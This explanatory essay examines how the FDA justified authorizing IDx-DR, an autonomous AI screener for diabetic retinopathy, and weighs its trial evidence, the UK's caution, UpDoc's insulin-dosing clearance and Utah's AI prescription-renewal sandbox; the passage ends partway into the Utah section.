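# Narrow Scope and Fail-Safe Referral as Conditions for Autonomous AI Diagnosis

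## Diabetic eye screening and what it means to remove the clinician

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so doctors screen for it in people who still see well, usually once a year. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorized software called IDx-DR to do part of that screening alone. The software analyzes photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than a mild degree of the disease, without a clinician reading the photographs. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorized in any field of medicine.

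IDx-DR screens for one disease in one group of patients, and it can only recommend seeing a specialist or being screened again in a year. Much of the debate about autonomous medical AI since IDx-DR has been about whether broader systems should have to meet similar limits.

### The disease and the yearly exam

The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a chapter of its standards of care, describes how the damage develops. Tiny bulges called microaneurysms first appear in the walls of the retinal vessels. Later the vessels bleed, and parts of the retina lose their blood supply. The eye may respond by growing new vessels, a stage called proliferative retinopathy, which can lead to bleeding inside the eye and detachment of the retina. At any stage, the vessels can also leak fluid into the central retina, causing swelling called diabetic macular edema.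 In high-income countries, diabetic retinopathy is the most common cause of new cases of blindness among adults aged 20 to 74.

An estimated 9.6 million people in the United States had retinopathy in 2021, or 26.4% of those with diabetes, according to a *JAMA Ophthalmology* study summarized in Prevent Blindness' *Diabetic Retinopathy*. About 1.84 million had disease serious enough to threaten their vision.

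Diabetic retinopathy develops slowly at first. The American Diabetes Association estimates that it takes at least five years to develop after blood sugar first rises. The association also cites a population with well-managed type 2 diabetes in which few people developed significant retinopathy within three years of a normal exam. *Unravelling DR progression trends* (Eye on Optics, 2025) describes a study that compared retinal photographs of 22,109 US adults over time and found a higher risk of progression to vision-threatening disease in eyes that already had moderate to severe retinopathy.

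A patient may notice none of this, even when the disease is advanced, yet treatment can prevent much of the vision loss. In an early trial of laser treatment for proliferative retinopathy, severe vision loss occurred in 15.9% of untreated eyes and 6.4% of treated eyes. Doctors now also inject drugs that suppress the growth of new blood vessels. Mild disease usually needs no treatment, and the National Eye Institute tells patients that in the early stages their eye doctor will probably just monitor their eyes. Screening therefore has a long period in which it can detect the disease, and doctors can then monitor or treat it.

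The American Diabetes Association recommends that people with type 2 diabetes have their first full eye exam, with dilated pupils, at diagnosis, because they may have had high blood sugar for years without knowing it. People with type 1 diabetes have theirs five years after onset. Both groups then have exams about once a year. A patient with at least one clear exam and well-controlled blood sugar may wait up to two years, but a patient with any degree of retinopathy needs an exam at least once a year.

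Many patients miss these exams, though estimates of how many vary with the counting method. The federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) tracks the rate as a national health objective. Its latest figures, in *Increase the proportion of adults with diabetes who have a yearly eye exam*, show that 66.0% of adults with diagnosed diabetes had an eye exam in the past year as of 2023, only slightly more than the 64.8% in 2019. Among adults under 65, the rate was 66.1% for those with insurance and 35.2% for those without it, though the second number has a wide margin of error.

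Those percentages are self-reported in a survey. According to the ODPHP's notes on method, the question used to specify an exam with dilated pupils, but since 2019 it has covered any exam by an eye doctor or optometrist, so a visit for new glasses could count. Health plans report lower rates for most working-age members. According to *Eye Exam for Patients with Diabetes*, from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), about half of the members with diabetes in commercial plans and in Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, had a retinal exam in 2022. The rate was around 70% in Medicare plans, which mainly serve people over 65. When the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the agency's head of ophthalmic devices, Malvina Eydelman, said in a statement published by Retinal Physician that about 50% of patients did not see their eye doctor yearly. That fits the commercial and Medicaid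 figures better than the survey's.

One reason people skip eye exams is that diabetic eye disease can be present without symptoms. In *Barriers to Regular Eye Examination in Individuals with Diabetes*, a survey at a diabetes center in Jordan, 62% of the patients who had never had an eye exam thought they did not need one without symptoms. About 56% said their doctor had never mentioned it, and almost a third reported practical obstacles such as transport. The proportions may well differ in the United States, but offering the exam where patients already receive diabetes care would address several of these obstacles.

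### One visit with IDx-DR

The FDA authorized IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and for use with a single camera model, the Topcon NW400. The manufacturer, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how a visit went at the ten primary care offices in the company-funded trial that supported the authorization.

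An ordinary member of the office staff operates the camera. In the trial, operators had to attest that they had never photographed an eye before, and they received one four-hour training session. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The four images then go over the internet to a server.

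An algorithm on the server first checks whether the images show the right area of the retina with adequate focus, color and exposure, and returns a result within seconds. If the images fail, the operator learns whether the problem is the framing or the picture quality, and tries again. After three failed attempts, the staff dilate the patient's pupils with eyedrops and make up to three more. About a quarter of the trial's participants needed the drops.

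Once the images pass, a second algorithm searches them for the signs that eye doctors rely on: microaneurysms, hemorrhages, and exudates, which are fatty deposits left by leaking vessels. Each kind of lesion has its own detector, and another program combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient.

That result concerns "more than mild" retinopathy, defined as level 35 or higher on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, the standard severity scale in retinopathy research, or diabetic macular edema, in at least one eye. Recommended care changes at this threshold. Under the American Academy of Ophthalmology guidance that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, people below it need only a yearly check. People with moderate retinopathy, levels 35 to 47, need more frequent follow-up, and people at level 53 or above, or with macular edema, need immediate evaluation.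 The software does not report which of the two groups above the threshold a patient belongs to.

The office receives one of two messages, quoted in full in Retinal Physician: "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" or "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months." If the images are never good enough, as happened with about 4% of participants in the trial, the software gives no diagnostic result.

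The device's labeling tells the provider what to do in each case, according to the FDA decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an entry in a database of FDA device records. After a positive result, the provider should immediately refer the patient to an eye care provider. After a negative result, the provider should strongly encourage the patient to test again at an appropriate time. If there is no result, the provider should retest or refer the patient at once. A patient whose images still fail after dilation should see an eye care provider, since they may have a cataract or even vision-threatening retinopathy.

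### What "autonomous" means

A diagnostic device is autonomous when a practice uses its result without a clinician interpreting the underlying data. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such devices from assistive AI, citing a stroke-detection program as an example of the latter. Assistive software supplies information to a clinician, who still makes the diagnosis. The distinction affects payment and liability as well as workflow. The autonomous retinal exam has its own billing code, for which Medicare set a national payment amount, and American Medical Association policy requires the creators of autonomous AI to assume liability for its performance.

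IDx-DR removed the need for a person to interpret retinal images. Primary care offices could already photograph the retina, but they then had to send the images to an eye care professional or a trained technician at a reading center. IDx-DR interprets the images itself, so the job does not pass to primary care providers, many of whom would not feel comfortable judging a retina. The patient can have an answer before leaving the office.

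People still handle the other steps. Federal law allows the device to be sold only to physicians or on a physician's order, so it is not a consumer test. A staff member takes the photographs. A health care provider reviews the result, explains it to the patient and arranges the referral. An eye specialist then does a new examination and decides on treatment. The American Diabetes Association accepts AI screening only if the program provides a route to timely referral, and it maintains that retinal photographs do not replace full eye exams.

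A specialist can examine only the patients who come to an appointment. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* covers 3,121 exams from a remote eye-screening program, each followed by a recommendation to see an eye care provider. Patients completed a visit within six months after only 32.3% of these exams.

Removing the reader matters most for patients who test negative, because the remaining human checks protect them less. If the software wrongly reports disease, the specialist who examines the patient can correct the error. But if it misses disease, no one has any reason to look at the photographs again, and the error stands until the next screening or until the patient sees an eye doctor for something else.

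### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A test like this has two measures of accuracy: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, software that flagged every patient would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

A patient needs a test's predictive value, not just its sensitivity and specificity, to judge how far to trust a particular result. Predictive value is the share of positive results (or of negative results) that are correct. Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of whom have more than mild retinopathy, take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

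| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Negative result | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 people with a positive result, 90 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 50%. Of the 820 with a negative result, 810 are free of it, so the negative predictive value is almost 99%. Half of the referrals are unnecessary, even though the test correctly classifies 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, because healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one.

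Predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If 300 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same test would produce 270 correct positives and 70 false ones, so the positive predictive value would rise to 79%, while the negative predictive value would fall to about 95%. In the IDx-DR trial, where roughly 24% of participants had more than mild retinopathy, 73% of positive results and 96% of negative results were correct. The trial recruited some participants because their blood sugar was poorly controlled, which made disease more likely. An office with healthier patients should expect a larger share of its referrals to be false alarms and a smaller share of its negative results to be wrong.

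### The route to market

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through its De Novo pathway, which Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), a law firm's briefing, describes as the pathway for novel devices of low to moderate risk. A new kind of device falls by default into class III, the most tightly regulated of the FDA's three classes. A successful De Novo request moves it to class I or II, under controls that the agency considers sufficient for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that makers of later devices of the same type can use IDx-DR as the point of comparison in a separate review process, 510(k). The FDA has also authorized two other systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

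## Why the FDA accepted a diagnosis without a clinician in 2018

IDx filed its De Novo request on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it on April 11. The software already had Breakthrough Device status, which gives a company intensive guidance while it develops a device for a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition (FDA, 2018). Even so, Abramoff, Tobey and Char recall in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that no prior approval could serve as guidance, and that they drew on ethical and accountability principles to write rules for evaluating autonomous AI. Michael Abràmoff founded IDx and was the lead author of its trial.

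The FDA explained its decision in a summary numbered DEN180001. The benefit-risk determination near the end explains why the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Most of that explanation is about how the disease progresses and what care patients receive after the test, with little about artificial intelligence.

### The argument for accepting the device

The FDA's determination, which Innolitics reproduces in full, begins with the benefits. Early detection allows treatment that may prevent serious vision loss, and a test in primary care could bring screening to more people, which the FDA cautiously calls "potential increased access." The FDA had evidence of the software's accuracy, but the determination cites none on how many more patients would get screened or how many would keep their sight.

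The device uses a standard retinal camera, so the FDA expects minimal physical harm. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from wrong results. The agency considers false negatives the main danger because a patient whose disease the software misses may be diagnosed and treated late.

The FDA gives several reasons for accepting that risk. The software is accurate, so it should miss few patients. After a negative result, the provider recommends another screening later, which gives another chance to find retinopathy because the disease progresses slowly. The FDA also expects all patients to keep seeing their eye care professional, because the software does not look for other eye diseases. It reasons that "some percentage" of the patients with false negatives will therefore be checked again for retinopathy at their annual eye exam.

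When the software misses retinopathy, a second test a year later protects the patient only if the disease progresses slowly enough that it does no lasting damage in the meantime, and if the software does not repeat its mistake. The FDA excluded some patients who might not be able to wait. It says providers should not use IDx-DR during pregnancy, when retinopathy can progress very rapidly. It also says they should not use it for patients who have blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, or who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.

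The determination discusses false positives more briefly. A false positive sends a patient without the disease to an eye care professional. The FDA mentions that false positives might cause alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many false ones. But doctors already recommend a yearly eye exam for people with diabetes, so the agency sees no significant added risk.

The FDA also considers mistakes by people who operate the device or read its results, and relies on training and a user manual to reduce them. The company's submission contained no specific information on patients' perspectives, so the agency judged how much a missed case or a needless referral matters without evidence of what patients thought about either.

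### The yearly exam that many patients miss

Both of the FDA's arguments about wrong results rely on the yearly eye exam. Yet the agency wanted screening in primary care because, by its own estimate, about half of patients do not see their eye doctor every year.

The argument about false positives mostly holds despite this problem, because it depends on what doctors recommend rather than on what patients do. If a patient who has skipped several exams gets a false alarm, the referral leads to an exam that was already overdue. The visit may still take time, cost money and cause worry.

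The argument about false negatives is weaker. Usual eye care can catch the software's mistakes only in patients who receive it, and the people who would benefit most from a test in primary care are those who don't. Their remaining protection is the next screening, if they return for it. The FDA acknowledged that the protection is partial by using the phrase "some percentage", but it did not estimate the percentage in its determination.

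A negative result could also make patients less likely to see an eye doctor. In *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review for family physicians, Savoy (2020) warned that other serious eye conditions may go undetected if patients or clinicians put off the comprehensive exam. In *UI-developed technology diagnoses leading cause of blindness*, the Iowa health system UI Health Care presents IDx-DR as a convenient way to complete the recommended annual retinopathy exam, and also explains that the test does not replace a comprehensive eye exam. Both statements are correct, but a patient who has just completed one annual exam may see little reason to book another.

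The FDA's documents differ on how often patients need the comprehensive exam. In the determination, the agency assumes an annual visit. In the press release, it told patients they would still need a complete exam at age 40, at age 60 and whenever they had vision symptoms. A 41-year-old without symptoms who followed only that advice and tested negative every year could go 19 years without seeing an eye doctor.

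How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the device. Among patients who would otherwise have had no exam, a test with the trial's sensitivity would find about 87 of every 100 who have the disease. The other 13 would be no worse off unless the result falsely reassured them. For patients who would otherwise have seen an eye doctor, the test might replace a better exam or a worse one. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found an average of 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, judged against the same severity scale. Those studies involved other patients, and no eye doctor examined the trial's participants, so they cannot show which exam would do better in the same office. The FDA's case is strong for people whom screening does not reach, but its determination contains no estimate of how many users would be in that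 position.

### Four conditions reconstructed from the decision

The FDA's reasoning depends on four features of IDx-DR: it answered a bounded question, it could only refer the patient or recommend rescreening, it abstained (gave no diagnostic result) when images were poor, and its false positives did little harm. The FDA never published a list of conditions under which software may diagnose without a clinician.

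The decision summary, its warnings and its special controls support these conditions. Special controls are requirements for a particular type of device, in addition to the general rules for all devices. FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) added the special controls for retinal diagnostic software to the federal regulations, so they also apply to later products of the same type.

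| Condition | Support in the 2018 decision | Related special controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded question | The intended use covers one disease threshold, adults without an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and one camera. Warnings exclude screening for glaucoma, other diseases and diabetes itself. | Accuracy data for each reported endpoint; a warning against screening for conditions outside the intended use |
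| Refer-or-rescreen output | Providers must refer patients after a positive result and encourage another test after a negative one. | Warnings that the device gives only a screening diagnosis, that follow-up care is critical, and that the device does not treat the disease |
| Abstention on poor images | The software reports insufficient quality instead of a disease result. Providers must then retest or refer the patient. | Training in taking good images; tests of that training; warnings about factors that affect image quality |
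| Low harm from false positives | A referral leads to an exam that doctors already recommend every year. | Data on specificity and positive predictive value, with confidence intervals |

The claim that the device answers a bounded question has the clearest support. Its intended use, the legally binding statement of the patients, purpose and equipment that an authorization covers, limits all three. These limits also support other parts of the argument. For example, excluding people with symptoms makes it more plausible that a patient with a false negative can wait for the next test.

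The warnings strongly support the limited output, but the special controls do not restrict a device to two messages. They require accuracy data across the range of results a device can give. A company could propose retinal software that reports several grades of disease if it tested each one and the FDA accepted the evidence. IDx-DR's two messages made the agency's argument easier because neither starts or stops a treatment.

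Abstention is the condition with the least support. The determination does not list the rejection of poor images among the reasons the risks are acceptable. It mentions image quality mainly as a benefit, noting that the software gave a result for 96.1% of participants whose disease status the reading center could establish. The FDA's table of risks includes the possibility that operators will supply inadequate images, but the measures it lists against that risk are labeling, training and human factors testing, which checks whether ordinary users can operate a device correctly. No special control explicitly requires the software to reject a bad photograph. The condition is still a fair inference from the device's design and from the warning that patients without a result must be retested or referred.

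The FDA's determination explicitly treats missed disease as a greater danger than a false positive, but the agency still requires safeguards against both. Its table of risks lists "additional unnecessary medical procedures" as a possible consequence of a false positive, and the agency requires clinical testing, software checks and control over technical changes to reduce that risk. For false negatives, it requires the same measures plus labeling, which fits its greater concern about missed disease.

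The low harm from a false positive also depends on what the software can recommend. A mistaken referral leads to an unnecessary visit, during which a specialist can correct the mistake. If the software could order an injection into the eye, a false positive would expose a healthy patient to the risks of the procedure.

### Training, a locked algorithm and access

A device could meet all four conditions and still send half of its diseased patients away for another year. The FDA also relied on measured accuracy, trained operators, a locked algorithm and better access to screening.

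Operators needed training because the software can analyze only the photographs they take. Before the trial, IDx tested and revised its camera procedure and teaching materials in three phases. Trainees had to certify that they had successfully photographed ten people. The company aimed for previously untrained staff to capture four adequate images from at least 80% of the people who completed the procedure, and in the trial the staff comfortably exceeded that target. The FDA required a training program for all devices of this type, along with testing of how the program affects users' performance.

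A locked algorithm no longer changes. Keane and Topol (2018), in *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, an editorial published alongside the trial, addressed a common misconception that such software keeps learning from each patient. Developers train it on a large set of images, then stop the training and fix the threshold for a positive result. IDx locked its system before the trial. An outside contractor held the results and images and kept the company from accessing the system, even for maintenance. The trial therefore measured the accuracy of one fixed version of the software.

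Companies improve their software after authorization, so the FDA also required a protocol for changes. The protocol specifies how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. IDx would have to submit a change of that size for 510(k) review before selling the new version. The regulation defines this type of device as containing an "adaptive algorithm", although the version the FDA evaluated did not adapt during use.

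The benefit of better access had the least evidence in 2018. Savoy noted two years later that nobody knew whether better detection with IDx-DR led to earlier treatment or less vision loss. Cost could also limit access. The camera alone cost roughly $15,000 to $22,000, and payments for retinal screening in doctors' offices were falling. Savoy thought many primary care practices might find the system too expensive.

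Later trials support parts of the FDA's expectation. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on detecting retinal lesions, summarizes the randomized ACCESS trial, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend specialist follow-up. These findings make it more plausible that testing at the point of care brings people into treatment. However, they measure attendance, and ACCESS studied young people, while the FDA had authorized IDx-DR for adults.

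Keane and Topol used mammography to show why attendance and accuracy may not be enough. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and by 2008 clinics were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. A large study later concluded that it did not improve diagnostic accuracy and might cause radiologists to miss cancers. The example shows that a detection tool can spread widely before anyone establishes that patients benefit, but it does not predict how an autonomous device will perform, because the mammogram software assisted human readers. Keane and Topol called for trials that measure whether patients who use AI diagnostic systems keep their vision.

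### The trial behind the accuracy claim

The FDA had much better evidence for accuracy. From January to July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, no known retinopathy and no visual symptoms. Each participant had the IDx-DR test and then had a second set of images taken at the same visit for comparison. The company funded the study, and an outside research organization managed and audited it.

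The researchers compared the software's results with a demanding standard. Professional photographers took stereo images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's photographs. They also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the thickness of the retina and can reveal swelling. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded images for major retinopathy studies, graded the stereo images by majority vote without knowing the software's results. The main analysis used these grades, and the researchers analyzed the OCT results separately.

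Of the 900 people who enrolled, 892 completed all procedures, and 819 of those had both a disease result from the software and a grade from the reading center.

| Software's result | Disease present, according to the reading center | Disease absent, according to the reading center | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. The main statistical analysis estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, against thresholds of 85% and 82.5%. When the FDA described the risk of a false negative as low, it presumably meant the risk across everyone tested, since the 25 missed patients made up only 3% of the participants in the table. Among people with more than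 mild retinopathy, the software missed about one in eight.

An almost identical system had earlier achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons why sensitivity was lower in the trial. In the laboratory study, the experts and the software judged the same photographs, whereas in the trial the readers had wider and better images, taken by professionals. The trial also enrolled patients as they came through ordinary clinics, which reduced the bias that can arise when researchers select cases.

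The choice of reference standard can greatly change a system's measured accuracy. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a later trial of an improved autonomous system, in which the Wisconsin center supplied two reference standards. Per-eye sensitivity was 97.3% against one and 79.6% against the other. An accuracy threshold such as 85% therefore means little unless the regulator also specifies who or what decides that the disease is present.

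### What Keane and Topol objected to

Keane and Topol welcomed the study as a milestone but thought it relatively small for a test of diagnostic accuracy. They also questioned its use of enrichment, which here meant recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The researchers began doing this partway through the trial because too few of the early participants had the disease. Of the 198 participants with the disease, 101 joined this way.

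Enrichment can distort a study if the people it adds have more severe disease than ordinary patients, since severe disease may be easier to detect. Abràmoff and colleagues had planned for enrichment before the trial, and the statistician who activated it did not know the software's results or the participants' disease levels. They adjusted specificity for enrichment but planned no correction for sensitivity, because they wanted more severe cases. They found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, which makes a large distortion less likely, though 198 cases are too few to rule out a modest one.

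Keane and Topol next objected that the software's true sensitivity could have been below the 85% threshold. The estimate was 87.2%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. With 198 diseased participants, the software would have had to flag about 90% of them for the whole interval to lie above the threshold.

The researchers formally tested whether they could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and the trial succeeded on both measures. They hoped to find a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and used those values to calculate how many participants they needed. But the paper's results present these higher figures as "superiority" endpoints that the software exceeded, and the FDA's summary calls them performance thresholds. The specificity result supports that stronger description, because its whole interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, lies above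 82.5%. For sensitivity, the trial showed only that the true figure was very probably above 75%, with a best estimate slightly above 85%.

The editorial also criticized the main analysis for excluding 40 participants whose images the reading center could not grade. The researchers had described their approach as "intent to screen", which suggests that everyone they set out to screen would count. If the software performed worse on these people, leaving them out would make it look better than it was. That worry is reasonable because cataracts and other clouding of the lens were much more common among the excluded participants.

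Abràmoff and colleagues answered this point in the trial paper with a worst-case calculation, which assumed that the software had been wrong about all 40 people. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, and specificity was 89.8%. They noted that these results still ruled out a sensitivity as low as 75% and a specificity as low as 77.5%. Keane and Topol replied that the paper did not mention that sensitivity would no longer reach 85% in this worst case.

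Both sides are right about the arithmetic, but the calculation deliberately assumes that the software misjudged every one of those patients, which would be surprising. The missing grades could not have hidden a sensitivity below 75%, but they could have determined whether the software met the 85% threshold. The FDA's summary is slightly inconsistent about the source of the exclusions. One passage attributes 40 to the reading center and 33 to the software, as the paper does, while elsewhere the figures are 35 and 38. The total is 73 either way, and the summary gives the same worst-case sensitivity.

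Keane and Topol also argued that the trial included too few people with the most severe disease to show how well the software detects it. The software flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, but with so few people, its true miss rate could still be above 10%.

These criticisms weaken the FDA's claim that the trial "robustly demonstrated" safe and effective performance, though none of them implies that the software was useless. The evidence showed that the test was fairly accurate but had a real chance of falling short of its sensitivity target. Whether that was enough depended on the rest of the FDA's argument, especially the chance that someone would find missed disease later.

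### How Europe and Britain treated automated grading

In the European Union, a CE mark shows that a device meets the requirements for sale, but screening programs do not have to use it. EyeArt, one of the systems the FDA later authorized, has the mark. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a study of EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national program, where its sensitivity for retinopathy that needed referral was 95.7%.

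British authorities have been slower to adopt such software in national screening. Scotland has used an older, rules-based program to grade images since 2011, while the rest of the UK has relied on human graders. In 2021 the UK National Screening Committee concluded that automated systems showed promise but lacked enough evidence for widespread use, according to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). A newer review found that most systems were as good as human graders at finding more severe disease, but worse at recognizing people with no disease. Performance varied between products and places, and for some systems it might also vary with a patient's age or ethnicity. The review found no new UK studies on value for money. It concluded that some systems were as good as the first human grader and that the National Health Service could test them in practice. In May 2026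 the committee still did not recommend automated grading, but it opened a consultation on the new evidence, with responses due by August 3.

The access argument is less persuasive in the UK, which already invites everyone aged 12 and over with diabetes to regular screening and has trained staff grade the photographs. A second grader examines images that show damage or are hard to read, and a third settles disagreements. Automation appeals there mainly because it could reduce the graders' workload. If software replaced the first grader, the photographs it cleared could bypass human review, as they do with IDx-DR. But the patients would lose a trained reader they already have, whereas many of the Americans the FDA hoped to reach were getting no exam at all.

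## The view that autonomy should grow one bounded task at a time

The FDA judged IDx-DR only on the one task it performs. In one view, regulators should treat autonomous medical AI the same way, using the four conditions behind the 2018 decision as a template. Software would get authority over a single well-defined task, and regulators would consider another only after its maker had shown that it does the first safely.

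The case for this view combines arguments by Michael Abràmoff and his coauthors with advice from lawyers and consultants who see a more recent clearance as a model for others. No one quoted here presents the view as a list of four conditions. Most of them have a stake in it. Abràmoff founded the company behind IDx-DR, and the advisers sell services to companies that want FDA clearance.

### The case for a template

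The FDA authorizes a device for a stated use, so a company with one bounded task can follow existing rules. The agency cleared UpDoc, software that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that the Nixon Law Group thinks the clearance may provide a "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI" that needs no new regulatory process. In *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, lawyers at McGuireWoods call it "a viable regulatory pathway" for products with language models that talk to patients. They support the bounded task more than the growth of autonomy, though, and expect clinical AI to keep assisting clinicians, partly because state laws restrict who may practice medicine.

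Responsibility is also easier to assign for a single task. Abramoff and colleagues make the creator's liability part of the definition of autonomous AI. A company can accept that liability, and an insurer can price it, if both know what kinds of error the device can make and roughly how often. They would know much less about the errors of a system that answers any medical question. Abramoff and colleagues also offered their evaluation rules partly to help physicians understand a system's limitations, which are easier to learn when the system does only one task.

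Payment follows similar logic. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest a way to price an autonomous service so that it reaches more patients without raising total spending. Suppose *n* patients should have an exam, a fraction *c* of them now get it, and insurers pay *v* per exam. Current spending is *v* × *n* × *c*. If software could examine all *n* patients for the same total, the payment per patient would be *v* × *c*, which they call the access-maximizing value. With a current payment of $100 and half the patients examined, the new payment would be $50. They warn that their first author, as an AI creator, may be biased about payment. Their formula needs a defined service, a known group of patients and a count of those who already receive it, which are available for the yearly diabetic eye exam but not for general medical advice. They do not, however, argue that medical AI must stay narrow.

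A defender of the template can add that small steps limit the damage from a mistake. If a device for one task performs badly, a regulator can withdraw it without disrupting a clinic's other uses of AI. Patients also do not have to wait for agreement on how to judge much broader systems, a question that the FDA opened for discussion in 2026.

### Insulin doses from a clinician's plan

The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as prescription software for adults with type 2 diabetes. A health care provider first enters a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the algorithm for adjusting the dose, and the safety protocols for blood sugar that is too high or too low. The patient then uses a phone app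 to report blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, speaking or connecting a glucose monitor. The software calculates the next instruction from the provider's plan.

That calculation is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. A provider might, for example, tell the software to add two units whenever the average morning reading over three days is above target, up to a maximum of 40 units. The software would apply the rule between appointments but would not choose the rule or exceed the maximum.

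The FDA wrote "Not applicable" in the space for clinical studies. The agency compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system with the same intended use, and found the two substantially equivalent. The company submitted software documentation and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. IDx, which had no earlier device for comparison, had needed a clinical trial.

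UpDoc's forerunner shortened the time to an optimal insulin dose and improved blood sugar control compared with standard care, according to a 2023 paper in *JAMA Network Open* cited by Digital Health Insights. The study was a randomized trial of a voice-based system at Stanford that ended in December 2022, three years before the FDA clearance, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). The trial makes the approach more credible, but it did not test the version that the FDA cleared.

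UpDoc's advertising is broader than the FDA's description. In June 2026 the company announced what it called the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The FDA's summary refers to a "Conversation Service", also labeled "UpDoc Agent", and a separate "Clinical Service", but it mentions no language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, was unsure whether the announcement concerned the device in that summary, while McGuireWoods treated it as the December clearance. Either way, the public summary does not show how closely the agency examined a language model.

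### Why separating conversation from decision keeps the task bounded

A language model can respond to almost anything a patient says, in almost any words, while a dosing rule accepts a few kinds of information and returns a number within a fixed range. If the model only collects the information and passes it to the rule, the device still only calculates the dose the plan calls for given the readings, whatever else comes up in the conversation. The company could replace the language model without changing the rule. Innolitics recommends this design, which it describes as a conversational layer around a deterministic core, to developers who want to avoid the longer De Novo process.

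The separation prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the model can still make other errors in a conversation. Suppose a patient says that her blood sugar was 180 after dinner and 110 this morning. If the model records 180 as the morning reading, the rule may raise the dose because of a false reading, even though the rule was applied correctly. Innolitics identifies the main remaining risk of such a design as the model extracting the wrong facts or sending them to the wrong place. The FDA's summary gives no figure for how accurately the Conversation Service extracts and sends facts.

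The model could also misstate a correct instruction or answer a question the plan does not cover, such as whether to skip insulin before surgery. The task stays bounded only if the software repeats doses exactly and sends any question outside the plan to a clinician.

UpDoc's clearance also shows how a bounded task can grow. The FDA approved a plan that lets the company make certain future changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed tests. These changes include a different default target for blood sugar, a new maximum for the dose that providers can set, more languages, and support for doses that depend on meals. Every change must preserve the deterministic dosing logic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. The expansion is controlled, although a mealtime dose requires information about food that a simple morning adjustment does not.

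### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

In Utah, an AI service run by the health technology company Doctronic decides whether to renew residents' existing prescriptions. It charges $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The service operates in a regulatory sandbox, a program in which the state suspends certain rules so that a company can test a technology. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025, the state promised not to enforce its licensing rules against these renewals for a year. The service opened in January 2026.

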